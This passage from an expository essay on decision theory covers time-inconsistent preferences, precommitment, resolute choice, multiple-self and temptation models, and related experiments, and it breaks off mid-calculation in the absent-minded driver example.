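Under exponential discounting, an agent's discount factor is the same for every period of delay, so its preference between two dated rewards doesn't change as they get closer. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the agent can have either 10 at date 1 or 15 at date 2. At date 0, these are worth 10 × 0.9 = 9 and 15 × 0.81 = 12.15. At date 1, they are worth 10 and 15 × 0.9 = 13.5. Both values have grown in the same proportion, so the agent still prefers to wait. With a factor of 0.5, the agent is very impatient and prefers the 10 at both dates (5 against 3.75, then 10 against 7.5).

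Strotz proved that only exponential discounting guarantees that an agent will keep preferring its earlier plan, if the discount depends only on how far away a reward is. Let λ(d) be the weight on a reward d periods away. A plan for the future depends on the ratios between the weights on different dates. When one period passes, a reward that was d periods away is only d − 1 periods away, so its weight changes from λ(d) to λ(d − 1). The ratios stay the same only if this change multiplies every weight by the same number, which requires λ(d) = k^d for some constant k.

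A person can still treat some dates as special. Strotz gives the example of valuing champagne more on 26 September because it is his birthday. That extra weight is tied to the calendar date, so it stays the same as the day approaches and does not disrupt his plans. Plans become unstable when the weights depend on how far away a date is and the discount rate is not constant.

### Present bias

Now suppose the agent values every future reward at half its size, however distant. At date 0, the 15 is worth 7.5 and the 10 is worth 5, so the agent plans to wait. At date 1, the 10 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 15 is still worth only 7.5. The agent takes the 10, although it has learned nothing new.

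The earlier mixture of patient and impatient subagents produced the same kind of reversal, but this agent has no such mixture. Its selves at date 0 and date 1 follow the same rule, but their ends conflict because each measures delay from its own date.

A trader can exploit this agent if the agent does not foresee the change in its preferences. Suppose the agent starts with a right to 10 at date 1. At date 0, it pays a small fee to swap this for 15 at date 2, and at date 1 it pays another fee to swap back. It ends up with what it started with, minus two fees.

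Psychologists often use a smoother formula called hyperbolic discounting, after the shape of its curve. Foxall gives it as V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the reward's present value, A is its size, D is the delay and k measures impatience. With k = 1, a reward of 15 eleven days away is worth 15/12 = 1.25, and a reward of 10 ten days away is worth 10/11, or about 0.91. Ten days later, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one only 7.5.

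In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that present bias, which looks like a defect, can come from caring about the future. On their account, a forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being at every future date, not just its momentary enjoyment, and this makes it necessarily time inconsistent.

To see why, suppose an agent's well-being today is its enjoyment today, plus half of its well-being tomorrow, a quarter of its well-being the day after, an eighth of the next day's, and so on. Enjoyment tomorrow then counts for a half. Enjoyment the day after also counts for a half, a quarter directly and another 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 because it raises tomorrow's well-being. The total is a half for every later date too, so this is the agent that halves all future rewards. The argument depends on the agent caring directly about its well-being beyond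 the next day, because an agent that gave direct weight only to the next day's well-being would discount exponentially.

### Evidence of reversals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. In 1972, the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green let pigeons choose between immediate access to grain for two seconds and access for four seconds after a four-second delay. The pigeons took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a wait, the first key led to the same two options and the second led only to the larger reward. When the wait was short, the pigeons pecked the first key and then took the smaller reward, but when it was long enough, they pecked the second key.

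The pigeons acted as if they were binding their future selves, but they need not have foreseen a lapse. They could have learned from experience that one key led to a small meal and the other to a large one, and they valued the large one more when both meals were still some time away.

Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein (1995) found the same pattern in people choosing between real rewards. As the delays to both rewards got shorter, 34 of 36 participants switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

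Millner and Heal's objection to one-off choices suggests that such results do not always show people abandoning their plans. People may only be unsure whether they will get a promised reward.

Suppose a woman does not discount future rewards but is unsure how reliable the experimenter is. She thinks the probability that a promise survives each period is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. Today she prefers 13.5 in two periods to 10 in one, because their expected values are 7.155 and 7. She also prefers 10 now to 13.5 in one period, which has an expected value of 9.45. These answers look like present bias. But if the promise still stands after one period, that is evidence that the experimenter is reliable, and she raises the probability of the 0.9 case to about 0.64. Waiting another period for the 13.5 is then worth about 10.2, so she keeps to her plan instead of taking the 10. An experimenter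 who asks her again later therefore also has to find out how her beliefs have changed.

### One decision, three ways of choosing

Binding is one of several responses to a foreseeable change of preference. Pettigrew (2021) compares them in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* using an example. At 1 pm, a man who has been working all morning decides whether to log on to social media. If he logs on, he can log off at 1:05 or stay until 1:30. At 1 pm he prefers five minutes online to none, and none to thirty. He knows that once online he will prefer thirty minutes to five, and five to none. After he logs off, his original preferences will return.

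| Way of choosing | What he does | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | Logs on, expecting to log off at 1:05, but stays | Thirty minutes |
| Sophisticated, with no means of binding himself | Foresees that he would stay and does not log on | No time online |
| Sophisticated, with a time-limiting app | Installs the app and logs on | Five minutes, less the cost of the app |
| Resolute | Plans to log off at 1:05 and does so | Five minutes |

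A naive agent acts on its current preferences without predicting that they will change. This saves effort and is reasonable when preferences are stable. But in this example, it leads to the outcome the man likes least, both before and after his preferences change.

A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and picks the best plan that it will actually carry out. This protects the man from the worst outcome but, as Pettigrew points out, does not explain how he could rationally get the best one. Foresight can even leave an agent worse off, as the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin showed in a 1999 example. An agent values any future reward at half its worth and can have one treat in the next four weeks, worth 3 in the first week, 5 in the second, 8 in the third and 13 in the fourth. A naive agent plans to wait for the 13 but gives in during the third week and gets 8. A sophisticated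 agent knows that it would give in then, so in the second week it would take 5 over half of 8. Knowing this too, it takes 3 in the first week over half of 5.

Binding, which Strotz called precommitment, avoids this by removing the later choice or making it costly. Strotz took his nine-month academic salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He thought it rational to pay for such arrangements, and asked why they were not more common. His answer was uncertainty. People do not know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they also pay to keep their options open. (Some people avoid tempting options for a different reason, which is that resisting them takes effort.)

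In resolute choice, proposed by the philosopher Edward McClennen, the agent adopts the plan that is best by its current preferences and later carries it out, without needing an app, because it made the plan and remembers doing so. McClennen defends this partly on the grounds that it benefits both selves. At both 1 pm and 1:05, the man prefers five minutes online to none. If he could not rely on himself to log off, he would not go online at all, so both selves benefit from his being resolute.

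But by 1:05 he is already online. He can ignore the plan and enjoy the full half hour, since nothing he does now could take away his five minutes. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates this difficulty. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. She will receive the money before she is due to drink, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks. She therefore seems to have no reason to drink, and if she knows this at midnight, she cannot sincerely intend to.

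McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier answer that she should drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a rational agent follows the method of deliberation that serves it best, which may not be to pick the best act each time. Someone who carries out such plans gets the million dollars, unlike someone who always reconsiders. This shows that being resolute would be useful, but not that drinking is rational once the money is safe, a conclusion many philosophers find absurd.

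Pettigrew objects more broadly that if a resolute agent ever adopts a plan for its whole life, it can never rationally act on preferences that it forms later. He sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control over the agent.

### Why keep to a plan at all

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, defends a more limited kind of stability. People have little time to deliberate and need to coordinate their actions, so they benefit from habits of not reopening settled questions. A person with such habits often keeps an intention without considering whether to drop it. Bratman judges the habits by their results, but adds restrictions to avoid "rule worship", a term critics of rule-based ethics use for following a rule even when breaking it would clearly be better.

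Habits help the man if he logs off at 1:05 without thinking, but if he does think about it, he needs a reason to stop. Bratman proposes that planners should also consider how they will see things when the plan is over. At 1:31 the man would regret having stayed online, which is a reason to log off. The same test does not support drinking the toxin, because nobody would regret having kept the million dollars and stayed well. Bratman's proposal matches most people's judgements about both cases better than McClennen's view does. But Bratman still has to explain why the man at 1:05 should care more about his preferences at 1:31 than about his present ones, and he accepts that regret is sometimes misguided.

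Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that plans are so important. Someone who takes a break from an urgent memo to browse the web will lose nothing by browsing for one more second, but will miss the deadline if she always reasons this way. On their view, she has to stop early enough to finish, but she doesn't have to stop at a time she chose in advance. Their account suits long projects with many possible stopping points, but helps less with a single choice at 1:05 between five minutes and thirty.

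The cause of a change in preference may also matter. Spohn argues in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* that the same formal model can describe two situations that call for different strategies. The man's tree lists his options, the times and his preferences, but not why his preferences change. If he would want to stay online because the site holds his attention, binding himself seems sensible. If he would want to stay because the conversations there are better than he remembers at his desk, his 1:05 preference may be better informed.

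### Bargaining with one's later selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has an explanation of willpower that needs neither an app nor a special respect for plans. He starts from the fact that most temptations come back. Suppose the agent who halves future rewards will face the same choice three times, each time between 10 immediately and 15 one period later. Today's self values the possible results as follows:

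| Today's self | Both later selves wait | Both later selves take the 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waits for the 15 | 7.5 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 22.5 | 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 17.5 |
| Takes the 10 | 10 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 25 | 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 |

Today's self gains 2.5 by taking the 10, whatever the later selves do, but it would rather have every self wait than have every self give in. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone is selfish than if no one is. Because similar choices recur, Ainslie describes the will as a bargain among successive selves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

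The bargain depends on the smoker's predictions about her own behavior. If she has resisted for a month, she expects to resist tomorrow, and that expectation makes today's effort worthwhile. Smoking today would be evidence that she will also smoke tomorrow, so tomorrow's self would have less to gain by resisting. Because one cigarette puts the whole series at risk, she compares the sum of the later, larger rewards (22.5) with the sum of the smaller ones (20), instead of comparing 7.5 with 10 for today alone. Foxall calls this bundling.

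This explains why one lapse can matter so much, and why people favour clear rules such as "never before six o'clock". It also explains why the bargain fails if the smoker can present today as an exception, because it is her birthday or she has had bad news. She can then take the cigarette without expecting to smoke tomorrow, and so hopes for 25. Rules that allow no exceptions are harder to evade, but they can make a person rigid.

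The comparison with a repeated game has limits. Two people in such a game can punish each other for past selfishness, but a later self cannot punish an earlier one. It can only lose confidence, and this deters today's self only if today's self cares about it. The agent must also not foresee a definite last choice. With exactly three choices, the third self has no later choices to protect and takes the 10. If the second self foresees this, it has nothing to protect either, and the same reasoning applies to the first. Finally, today's choice must change what happens later and not merely reveal it. If the smoker's character has already fixed what she will do tomorrow, abstaining today may be evidence that she will abstain tomorrow, but it does not help bring that about. Ainslie's account is most convincing where a person's confidence in her own resolve affects how she acts.

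### Foreseeable changes of value

Tempted people usually regain their old preferences within hours, but some changes in preference last for decades, and nobody can expect the earlier view to return. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks for her consent as a corrupted later self and not as him.

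A variant of the case shows what can happen when neither self can bind the other. The man will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can commit $50,000 of it now to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each self prefers to give away his half whatever the other does. The two gifts cancel out, and both selves would have preferred to keep the money. Like the repeated temptation, this is a prisoner's dilemma, but it happens only once, so the selves have no stream of future choices on which to base Ainslie's kind of bargain.

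Pettigrew's example of adoption makes it harder to defend a general rule of siding with the earlier self, though the young idealist may attract the same sympathy that most people have for the man who wants to get back to work. Someone with close friends and valued voluntary work prefers to stay childless, but knows that after adopting a child she would value parenthood more than the life she gave up. Few would call the parent a corrupted self whom the childless self ought to restrain. Pettigrew also points out that on many theories of autonomy, removing options reduces autonomy. If each self has its own claim to autonomy, binding a later self takes some of that autonomy away, but binding may be a way of exercising autonomy if only the whole person has such a claim.

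One response is to deny that the basic values change. Someone who loves rollercoasters at 20 and steam trains at 90 may have wanted physical pleasure all along. But Pettigrew cannot find a constant desire that would explain why a new parent's values change. Another response is to ask which preferences the person would prefer to have. This doesn't resolve the conflict if those higher-level preferences also change, so that she approves of her current values while childless and of her new ones once she is a parent.

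Pettigrew proposes that each self should decide by a weighted average of the utilities of all the person's selves, past, present and future. Suppose her present self rates adopting at 4 and not adopting at 6. Her later self would rate adopting at 9 if she adopted, and not adopting at 6 if she did not. With equal weights and no other selves, adopting scores 6.5 and not adopting scores 6. If her present self has three quarters of the weight, adopting scores 5.25 and not adopting still scores 6. The proposal makes the conflict precise, but the answer depends on the weights and on comparing the strength of different selves' preferences. Strotz had already warned that choices over time raise the same problem as comparing the utilities of different people.

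### Whether one self can be irrational for disagreeing with another

All these proposals treat disagreement between a person's selves at different times as a problem for that person. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden denies that it is a special problem for rationality. A time-slice is a person at one moment. In Hedden's view, the attitudes people ought to have at a time do not depend directly on their attitudes at other times, and their beliefs about their own past and future attitudes play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

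An obvious objection is that a person should be more consistent than a group of people. Hedden imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while a conference of physicists who hold the same range of views does not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists can rationally disagree because they have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, rationality would require them to agree too.

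Hedden's main argument uses puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates two exact copies, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person as the original. But what the copy in Los Angeles should believe depends only on her evidence, so we can know it without settling that disagreement. Hedden concludes that rules of rationality should not mention whether two time-slices belong to the same person. He adds that being rational means responding sensibly to one's present perspective, and that the past can matter only through its effects on one's present mental state.

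Hedden takes the same approach to action as to belief, and holds that rationality applies only to the decisions a person can make at a given moment. The young Russian's two selves are like the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each act reasonably but together do badly. Similarly, the naive man at his computer believes at 1 pm that he will log off, so logging on is the right decision given that belief, and at 1:05 he does what he then prefers. If he has made the same mistake every afternoon for a month, his belief is unreasonable, but that is a fault in his 1 pm self rather than a conflict between his selves.

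In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Podgorski (2016) argues that some rules of rationality govern processes that take time, such as reasoning. Someone can have acceptable attitudes at each moment and still reason badly from one to the next. Podgorski argues that Hedden's case does not count against rules of this kind. Hedden answers that Podgorski's examples are unconvincing, but he allows that there might be requirements on reasoning, as long as they derive from requirements that apply at particular moments. A pattern of reasoning would then be good because it tends to lead to better attitudes.

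Hedden's explanation of Frank is harder to extend to preferences, because it relies on the idea that a body of evidence supports one set of beliefs. There may be no comparable evidence about whether a person should prefer the seaside or the mountains. Suppose she packs for the seaside at breakfast, for the mountains at lunch and for the seaside again at tea. Each decision may be permissible when she makes it, yet she never leaves the house. Hedden could say that she is unfortunate but not irrational, or that she should notice at each moment that more packing is a waste of time. Bratman could say more simply that she had already decided at breakfast and had no reason to reopen the question.

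Even someone who never changes her mind can face a related difficulty. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that rationality includes at least one requirement across time, which is to work out the details of one's partial plans. A traveller who has decided to go to the mountains may not need to choose a train on any particular day before she leaves, but her plan will fail if she never chooses one.

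## Temptation and the division between planner and doer

A person's present and future selves never exist at the same time, so a conflict between them can't explain why someone feels pulled both ways at a single moment. In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a model in which both parties are present at once. Each person is both a short-sighted "doer", who judges options only by what they bring now, and a "planner", who cares about the person's whole life (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2017). Shefrin (2025) calls it the first formal economic model of individual choice with two systems. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, 1978) presented an early version that treated a person as an organisation, in which the planner resembles an owner who needs a manager to act in the owner's interest.

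Later economists made this idea more precise, and some of them found that they could describe temptation without assuming two parties at all.

### Preferences over menus

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, looked for signs of temptation in how people choose menus, the sets of options from which they will choose later. For example, a woman deciding in the morning where to have lunch wants to eat healthily but knows she will crave a burger at noon. An ordinary agent judges a menu only by its best item, but this woman prefers a restaurant that serves only salad to one that also serves burgers, even if she would order salad at either.

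Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of menus that meets versions of the continuity and independence conditions. They add one condition, set betweenness, which requires that if menu A is at least as good as menu B, a menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. The woman's combined menu is no better than salad alone, because at the salad restaurant she could eat the same salad with less temptation. It is no worse than burgers alone, because she could still order the burger, which is the most tempting item on either menu.

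An agent meets these conditions exactly when two utility functions, u and v, give the value of every menu A by the formula

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y each range over all the items in A. Commitment utility, u, is what an item is worth when it is the only one available. Temptation utility, v, measures its pull. If the agent chooses x, she gets u(x) minus the difference between the strongest temptation on the menu and the temptation of x itself. Gul and Pesendorfer interpret this difference as the cost of self-control.

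Suppose salad has a commitment utility of 5 and a temptation utility of 0, and the burger has 2 for each:

| Menu | What she eats | Commitment utility | Cost of self-control | Value of the menu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salad only | Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and burger | Salad | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Burger only | Burger | 2 | 0 | 2 |

At the mixed restaurant she resists, because resisting lowers her utility by 2 and eating the burger would lower it by 3. In the morning, she would still give up as much as 2 units of utility to have the burger taken off the menu. If the burger's temptation utility were 4, resisting would lower her utility by more than eating the burger would, so she would eat it, and the mixed menu would be worth only 2.

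A present-biased agent who foresees her own behaviour pays to remove an option only if there is some chance that she will take it, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's agent may pay to remove an option she is sure to refuse. Her choices of menu can also reveal how tempting she finds other dishes, even if she eats salad every day. An observer can offer her menus that pair salad with a burger, pizza or cake, and compare how much she values each menu.

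*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that set betweenness excludes some ordinary temptations. Suppose a dieter is equally likely to crave something sweet or something salty. Broccoli is worth 5 to her, and resisting a craving reduces that by 2. A menu of broccoli and cake is then worth 4 on average, and so is a menu of broccoli and crisps. A menu with all three is worth only 3, because something on it is sure to tempt her. The combined menu is worse than either of the smaller ones, which set betweenness does not allow. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases but leave them out to keep their agent close to the standard one.

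### An experiment with a tempting story

Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, tested whether people pay to avoid temptations that they expect to resist. The 120 participants at New York University each wrote down a strange event from their own lives, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The participants then spent 45 minutes watching a four-digit number that changed every second. At five random moments, they had to enter the last number they had seen, and they earned $2 for each correct answer. Anyone who read the winning story during the task gave up the payment for one of the five answers.

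Before the task, participants ranked three arrangements: no access to the story, guaranteed access at the reduced pay, and a free choice during the task. Toussaert randomly gave half of them the free choice regardless of their rankings, and made the others more likely to get the arrangements they had ranked higher. She could therefore observe people facing a temptation they had asked her to remove.

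Forty-three participants (35.8 per cent) ranked no access first, the free choice second and guaranteed access last, as the woman in the lunch example does. If all participants had ranked the arrangements at random, about 7.7 per cent would have chosen this order. On a stricter count, which treats people as indifferent between two arrangements unless they would pay something for the better one, the figure was 23.3 per cent. Only 2.5 per cent ranked the free choice and guaranteed access equally, as people would if they were certain to give in.

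Of the 43, 27 ended up facing the choice, and only one of those 27 read the story, compared with a quarter of the other participants who faced it.

The same ranking could come from people who expect to give in sometimes and therefore value the free choice somewhere between the other two arrangements. Toussaert checked this by asking participants to predict what someone with their ranking would do. Only one of the 43 predicted that the person would read the story. Participants who said they were interested in the story would pay more to remove it than those who did not ($0.20 on average, against $0.07), but participants who were less sure of resisting would not pay more than those who were surer.

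The free choice may also have affected performance. About 52 per cent of the people without access answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32 per cent of those with a free choice. People who wanted no access were more likely to end up without it, and may have been more diligent to begin with. After Toussaert adjusted for this, a gap of about 19 percentage points remained, but was only marginally significant.

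These results support Gul and Pesendorfer's central idea that an option can make people worse off even if they never take it. Toussaert points out that a smoking ban might therefore benefit former smokers who would not have relapsed. The results give less support to set betweenness as a general rule. At least 49 of the 120 participants gave rankings that violate it, mostly by putting the free choice first. The number is 30 on the stricter count. Many of these people may have wanted to keep their options open, which the theory does not allow for.

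### A patient self that pays for control

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, returned to the idea of two selves. One patient self lives through every period, while a new short-lived self acts in each period and cares only about that period. Both enjoy the same things in the present and differ only in how they regard the future. In each period, the patient self can change the short-lived self's preferences, though this lowers the utility of both. The short-lived self then acts on those preferences.

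One application is saving. The short-lived self would like to spend everything. With a particular utility function (the logarithm of consumption), the patient self gets it to save the fraction

δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

of its wealth each period, where δ is the patient self's discount factor and γ is the cost of control for each unit of enjoyment that the short-lived self gives up. With a discount factor of 0.9, the patient self would save 90 per cent if control were free. If γ is 1, it saves about 82 per cent.

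The patient self can avoid having to restrain the short-lived self by acting early. There is nothing to buy at a bank, so the short-lived self doesn't care how much cash it withdraws there. The patient self can have it withdraw only what should be spent that evening. The next short-lived self spends all of that cash at the nightclub, and the person saves 90 per cent without any struggle.

The short-lived self's indifference to the future also produces what looks like present bias, even though the patient self's preferences don't change. When two rewards are both in the future, the short-lived self doesn't care which is chosen, so the patient self can choose the one it prefers without effort. When one of them is available now, the patient self has to restrain the short-lived self in order to wait for the other, and sometimes waiting isn't worth the effort.

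However, the results depend too much on how the modeller divides time into periods. If a short-lived self cares only about its own period, inserting an empty period between a choice and its reward removes the temptation completely. *Timing and Self-Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) corrected this by letting the short-lived self care somewhat about later periods.

### When resisting gets harder

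In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the cost of self-control is proportional to the strength of the temptation resisted. Fudenberg and Levine think it often rises faster than that. They cite a 1999 experiment in which Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin had people memorise a number and then choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. Of those remembering a seven-digit number, 63 per cent chose the cake, compared with 41 per cent of those remembering a two-digit number. When people saw only photographs of the desserts, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent. Memorising seems to use something that resisting temptation also needs. If so, resisting one temptation should make further resistance harder. Psychologists have similarly proposed that self-control tires like a muscle, but they disagree about whether the effect is real.

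A cost that rises faster than in a straight line can make choices depend on the menu. Suppose the cost of resisting is the square of the immediate enjoyment that the person gives up:

| Dish | Immediate enjoyment | Value before the cost of control | Value when the menu is broccoli and yogurt | Value when ice cream is added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broccoli | 0 | 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
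| Frozen yogurt | 1 | 4 | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Ice cream | 2 | 1 | Not available | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The person chooses broccoli from the two-item menu and frozen yogurt from the longer one. Like the diner who switches from chicken to steak when frog's legs are available, she violates the condition that a single ordering of the dishes requires.

Borah and Garg (2020), in *Torn between want and should*, explain similar behaviour with a simple rule. A person first rules out the option she thinks she should avoid most, then takes the remaining option she most wants. A dieter choosing between a small cola and none rules out the small cola. If a large cola is also available, she rules that out instead and drinks the small one.

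Borah and Garg apply a looser version, in which a person may rule out several options, to an experiment by John List. When participants could share $5 with a stranger, 71 per cent gave something. When they could also take $1 from the stranger, only 35 per cent gave anything. On Borah and Garg's account, the chance to take money gave people a worse option to rule out than giving nothing. But because the number of options ruled out can differ between the two menus, the looser version can explain these results more easily than it could have predicted them.

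An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a large serving of a sugary drink that the dieter dislikes. Under Borah and Garg's simple rule, she would rule out the new drink and order the small cola. Under Fudenberg and Levine's model, she would still order nothing, because a drink she dislikes does not make resisting any harder.

### Whether the tempted agent is divided

Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has one complete ranking of menus in the morning. At lunch, she picks the dish with the highest sum of commitment and temptation utility, so a single ranking of dishes also describes that choice. Her preferences do not change between morning and lunch. Dekel and colleagues describe an agent of this general kind as facing temptation but otherwise being a "standard rational agent". She isn't vulnerable to a money pump, since her ranking of menus has no cycles. She will pay to have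 the burger removed, but she won't agree to its return unless someone pays her at least as much.

A tempted diner looks divided because she values the same salad less when a burger is on the menu. A utility function over dishes alone cannot represent this, but one over both dishes and menus can. Similarly, a diner who dislikes noise prefers the same meal in a quieter room, and nobody concludes that part of him wants the noise.

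The woman has already weighed craving against health in ranking the menus, so her choices are no more an independent measure of the two desires than a thirsty person's decision to drink. This is true even though her choices fix the relative size of the two utilities in the formula (doubling the burger's temptation would make her eat it), which may make the two functions look like subagents whose desires can be compared.

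Fudenberg and Levine prove that the game between the patient and short-lived selves always has the same outcome as a single agent's optimisation problem. If the cost of self-control is proportional to the enjoyment forgone, that agent also satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions. They add that their model could equally describe one self with two interacting subsystems. As with the veto committee, choices alone do not show whether the agent is divided. The memory experiment is better evidence, as is the drop in Toussaert's participants' scores if it is genuine, because both suggest that resisting temptation takes effort. However, an undivided agent could also find it tiring to keep its attention away from a temptation.

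Whether the woman has one self or several matters for policy. On Gul and Pesendorfer's account, taking the burger away makes her better off and harms nobody. If the craving belongs to a separate self, as in Strotz's picture of successive selves, taking the burger away harms that self, and a change is clearly an improvement only if every self gains.

### Dividing a budget between Hot and Cold

A model can make the division more substantial by giving each part something to control. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) divides a person into Hot, which is impulsive, Cold, which takes a broader view, and Ego, which has no tastes of its own and cares only about how well off the other two are. Ego cannot buy anything, but it decides how much of the person's budget Hot and Cold each control. The idea draws on work by Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo on how the brain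 shares out scarce resources. The budget could also be time or attention. In the psychologist Walter Mischel's marshmallow test, a child can have one treat now or two later, and the result may depend on how much attention goes to each part.

Hot and Cold share a body, so both benefit from everything that either of them buys. In the main example, they buy chocolate, which costs 2 per unit, and an ordinary good, which costs 1. Both like both goods. Hot would ideally spend 70 per cent of the whole budget on chocolate, and Cold would spend 40 per cent. For a budget of 100, the results are:

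| Cold controls | Cold buys | Hot buys | Total spent on chocolate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | Ordinary good for 20 | Chocolate for 70, ordinary good for 10 | 70 |
| 46 | Ordinary good for 46 | Chocolate for 54 | 54 |
| 80 | Ordinary good for 60, chocolate for 20 | Chocolate for 20 | 40 |

If Cold controls less than 30, Hot has enough money to bring the total spent on chocolate to Hot's ideal, whatever Cold does. If Cold controls more than 60, Cold can likewise bring the total to Cold's ideal. Between these limits, each spends everything on the good it favours. For example, when the total spent on chocolate is 54, Hot still wants more chocolate and Cold wants less, so neither has any reason to spend money on the other good.

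Each part therefore acts more extremely than it would alone. Hot would spend 30 on the ordinary good if it controlled all the money, but it buys none when it has to share. The person's total consumption nevertheless lies between the two parts' ideals. The result surprised Liu and colleagues, who had expected the parts either to moderate each other or to have no effect.

They also prove that Ego always chooses a division in the middle range if it gives each part some weight. If Hot already has its ideal, moving a little money to Cold clearly helps Cold and hardly hurts Hot, because small departures from an ideal do very little harm. The reverse holds at Cold's ideal. With equal weights, Ego gives Cold about 46 of the 100, as in the middle row of the table.

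This example shows that a mild conflict over goals can produce a severe conflict over action. Someone who saw only Hot's purchases would conclude that it cared only about chocolate. Unlike the conflict in the animal caught between food and water, this one wastes nothing, because the opposing purchases add up to a sensible basket.

Liu and colleagues note that if Ego could choose the basket itself, the model would reduce to an ordinary agent with one utility function. Ego gets the same basket whether it chooses the basket or only divides the budget. By varying Cold's share between 30 and 60, it can reach every total between the two parts' ideals, and any total outside that range is worse for both. The person's overall purchases are therefore exactly those of a single agent whose utility is the weighted sum of Hot's and Cold's. To tell the two apart, an observer would have to see which part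 controls what, or interfere with the division. If a distraction gave Hot more of the budget than Ego intended, spending on chocolate would rise by the same amount until it reached 70, and then stop.

The balance between such parts may shift. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Laurens Cherchye and others, who found that people's food purchases become less healthy from January to December. Cherchye and his coauthors explained this with a healthy self and an unhealthy self whose weights change over time. In the basic version of Liu and colleagues' model, Ego's weights are fixed, so at constant prices the person would buy the same basket every month. Liu and colleagues suggest an extension in which Ego can adjust the division only gradually.

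### Two motives with different ideal points

Hot and Cold disagree only about how much to spend on chocolate. Both would rather spend 40 than 20, and both would rather spend 70 than 90. Their preferences conflict only between 40 and 70, where moving closer to one's ideal amount means moving further from the other's.

In *A Theory of Choice Under Internal Conflict*, Teschl and Arlegi build a general theory on this pattern. A person has two motives, each with one ideal point on the same scale, and an option satisfies a motive less the further it is from that motive's ideal point in either direction. Someone deciding how many evenings a week to work might have an ambition best served by five and an attachment to her family best served by one. Her choices between one and five may look inconsistent to an observer who expects a single ranking, but Teschl and Arlegi show that conflict between two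 stable motives can explain some such choices. *Conflicts in Decision Making*, a survey of psychological research that leads up to the same theory, adds that these conflicts may prevent a person from forming a coherent preference at all.

Motives can also change as a person acts on them. Teschl and Arlegi prove that, under a condition of minimal rationality, such changes make her choices less inconsistent, although they had the opposite effect on the man who meant to spend five minutes online. Suppose the woman tries working two evenings a week and finds that three would now satisfy her ambition. Her motives then conflict only in the range from one evening to three, so fewer of her choices are in dispute. Teschl and Arlegi conclude that a person can resolve such a conflict only by choosing different actions, and that her definite preference emerges from doing so.

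The result depends on the rationality condition. If motives could change in any way, two evenings a week might frustrate the woman's ambition so much that satisfying it would then take six, and the conflict would grow. If the motives do move closer together, though, asking for her true preference at the start may be premature, because she does not yet have one.

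## How conflict arises in a system built for one purpose

Hot and Cold disagree because the model gives them different tastes from the start. Parts can also conflict over what to do without starting with opposed goals, when one cannot remember, calculate or observe what another can. An agent with a single goal can also create a part with a different goal when it delegates some of its work.

### A driver who cannot remember

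*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man sitting in a bar late at night and planning his drive home. His home is off the second exit of the highway, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

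If he can only choose between always exiting and never exiting, he should plan never to exit, which gives him 1 instead of 0. But suppose he follows this plan and reaches a junction. It is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to exit, although his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction. But if he always exits at junctions, he cannot have passed one already, so this must be the first, and he should drive on.

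He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

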